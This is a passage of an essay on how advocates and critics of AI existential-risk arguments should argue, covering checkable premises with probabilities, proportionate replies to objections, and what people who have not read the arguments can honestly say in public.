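Advocates don't always give arguments that readers can check. When someone asked people to state a clear argument for AI risk, Veedrac, who believes in the risk, was surprised at how poorly formed the answers were. A checkable argument has explicit premises, defined terms, and a probability for each premise. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* comes close to this standard. It lists six assumptions, with a probability for each, which together imply that a sufficiently advanced AI agent, planning for the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. If the risk came only from futures where all six held, and all were equally likely given the others, each would need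 to be about 84% likely for the total to reach 35%. A critic who got one of them down to 42% would halve the total.

Advocates should also answer good objections, and their answers should be about as short as the objections. Telling every critic to read another book adds to the reading burden that led people to use heuristics.

A critic has to answer the argument only if she says publicly that it fails. She then has to address a version that advocates would defend and say where it goes wrong, but she needn't have read everything. Grace, for example, admitted that other writers might already have filled some of the gaps she listed. A critic can also just show that a premise lacks support, without proving that humanity will survive.

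Swoboda and colleagues noted that newspapers and blogs cover scepticism about AI risk extensively, but that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically. Mockery makes this shortage worse. A commenter on Krueger's list of heuristics observed that its wording could leave both sides feeling justified and unwilling to talk. Safety researchers would feel justified because the heuristics sound so bad, and sceptics because they can see how to improve them.

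### What someone without time to read can say

Most people will never study the arguments for AI existential risk, and that's fine. They can rely on surveys of researchers, or on a base rate if they can say which cases it covers. They can also ask someone who has read both sides which premise that person doubts most, and they will learn more from the answer than from another week of news.

In public, she can honestly say, "I haven't studied this, and most claims like it turn out to be false." That is roughly what is written on Alexander's rock, so her listeners learn little from it, but it doesn't mislead them. She can also say that she would rather spend her time on the harm AI does now. She can't honestly call the arguments nonsense, because she doesn't know what they are. Likewise, someone who is worried but hasn't read the arguments can say that many researchers share his concern, but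 not that the arguments prove him right.

The distinction matters most for people others trust. A computer science professor who calls AI risk ridiculous based on a heuristic can mislead his listeners, as the queen's advisers misled her. He could prevent this by adding that he hasn't read the arguments.
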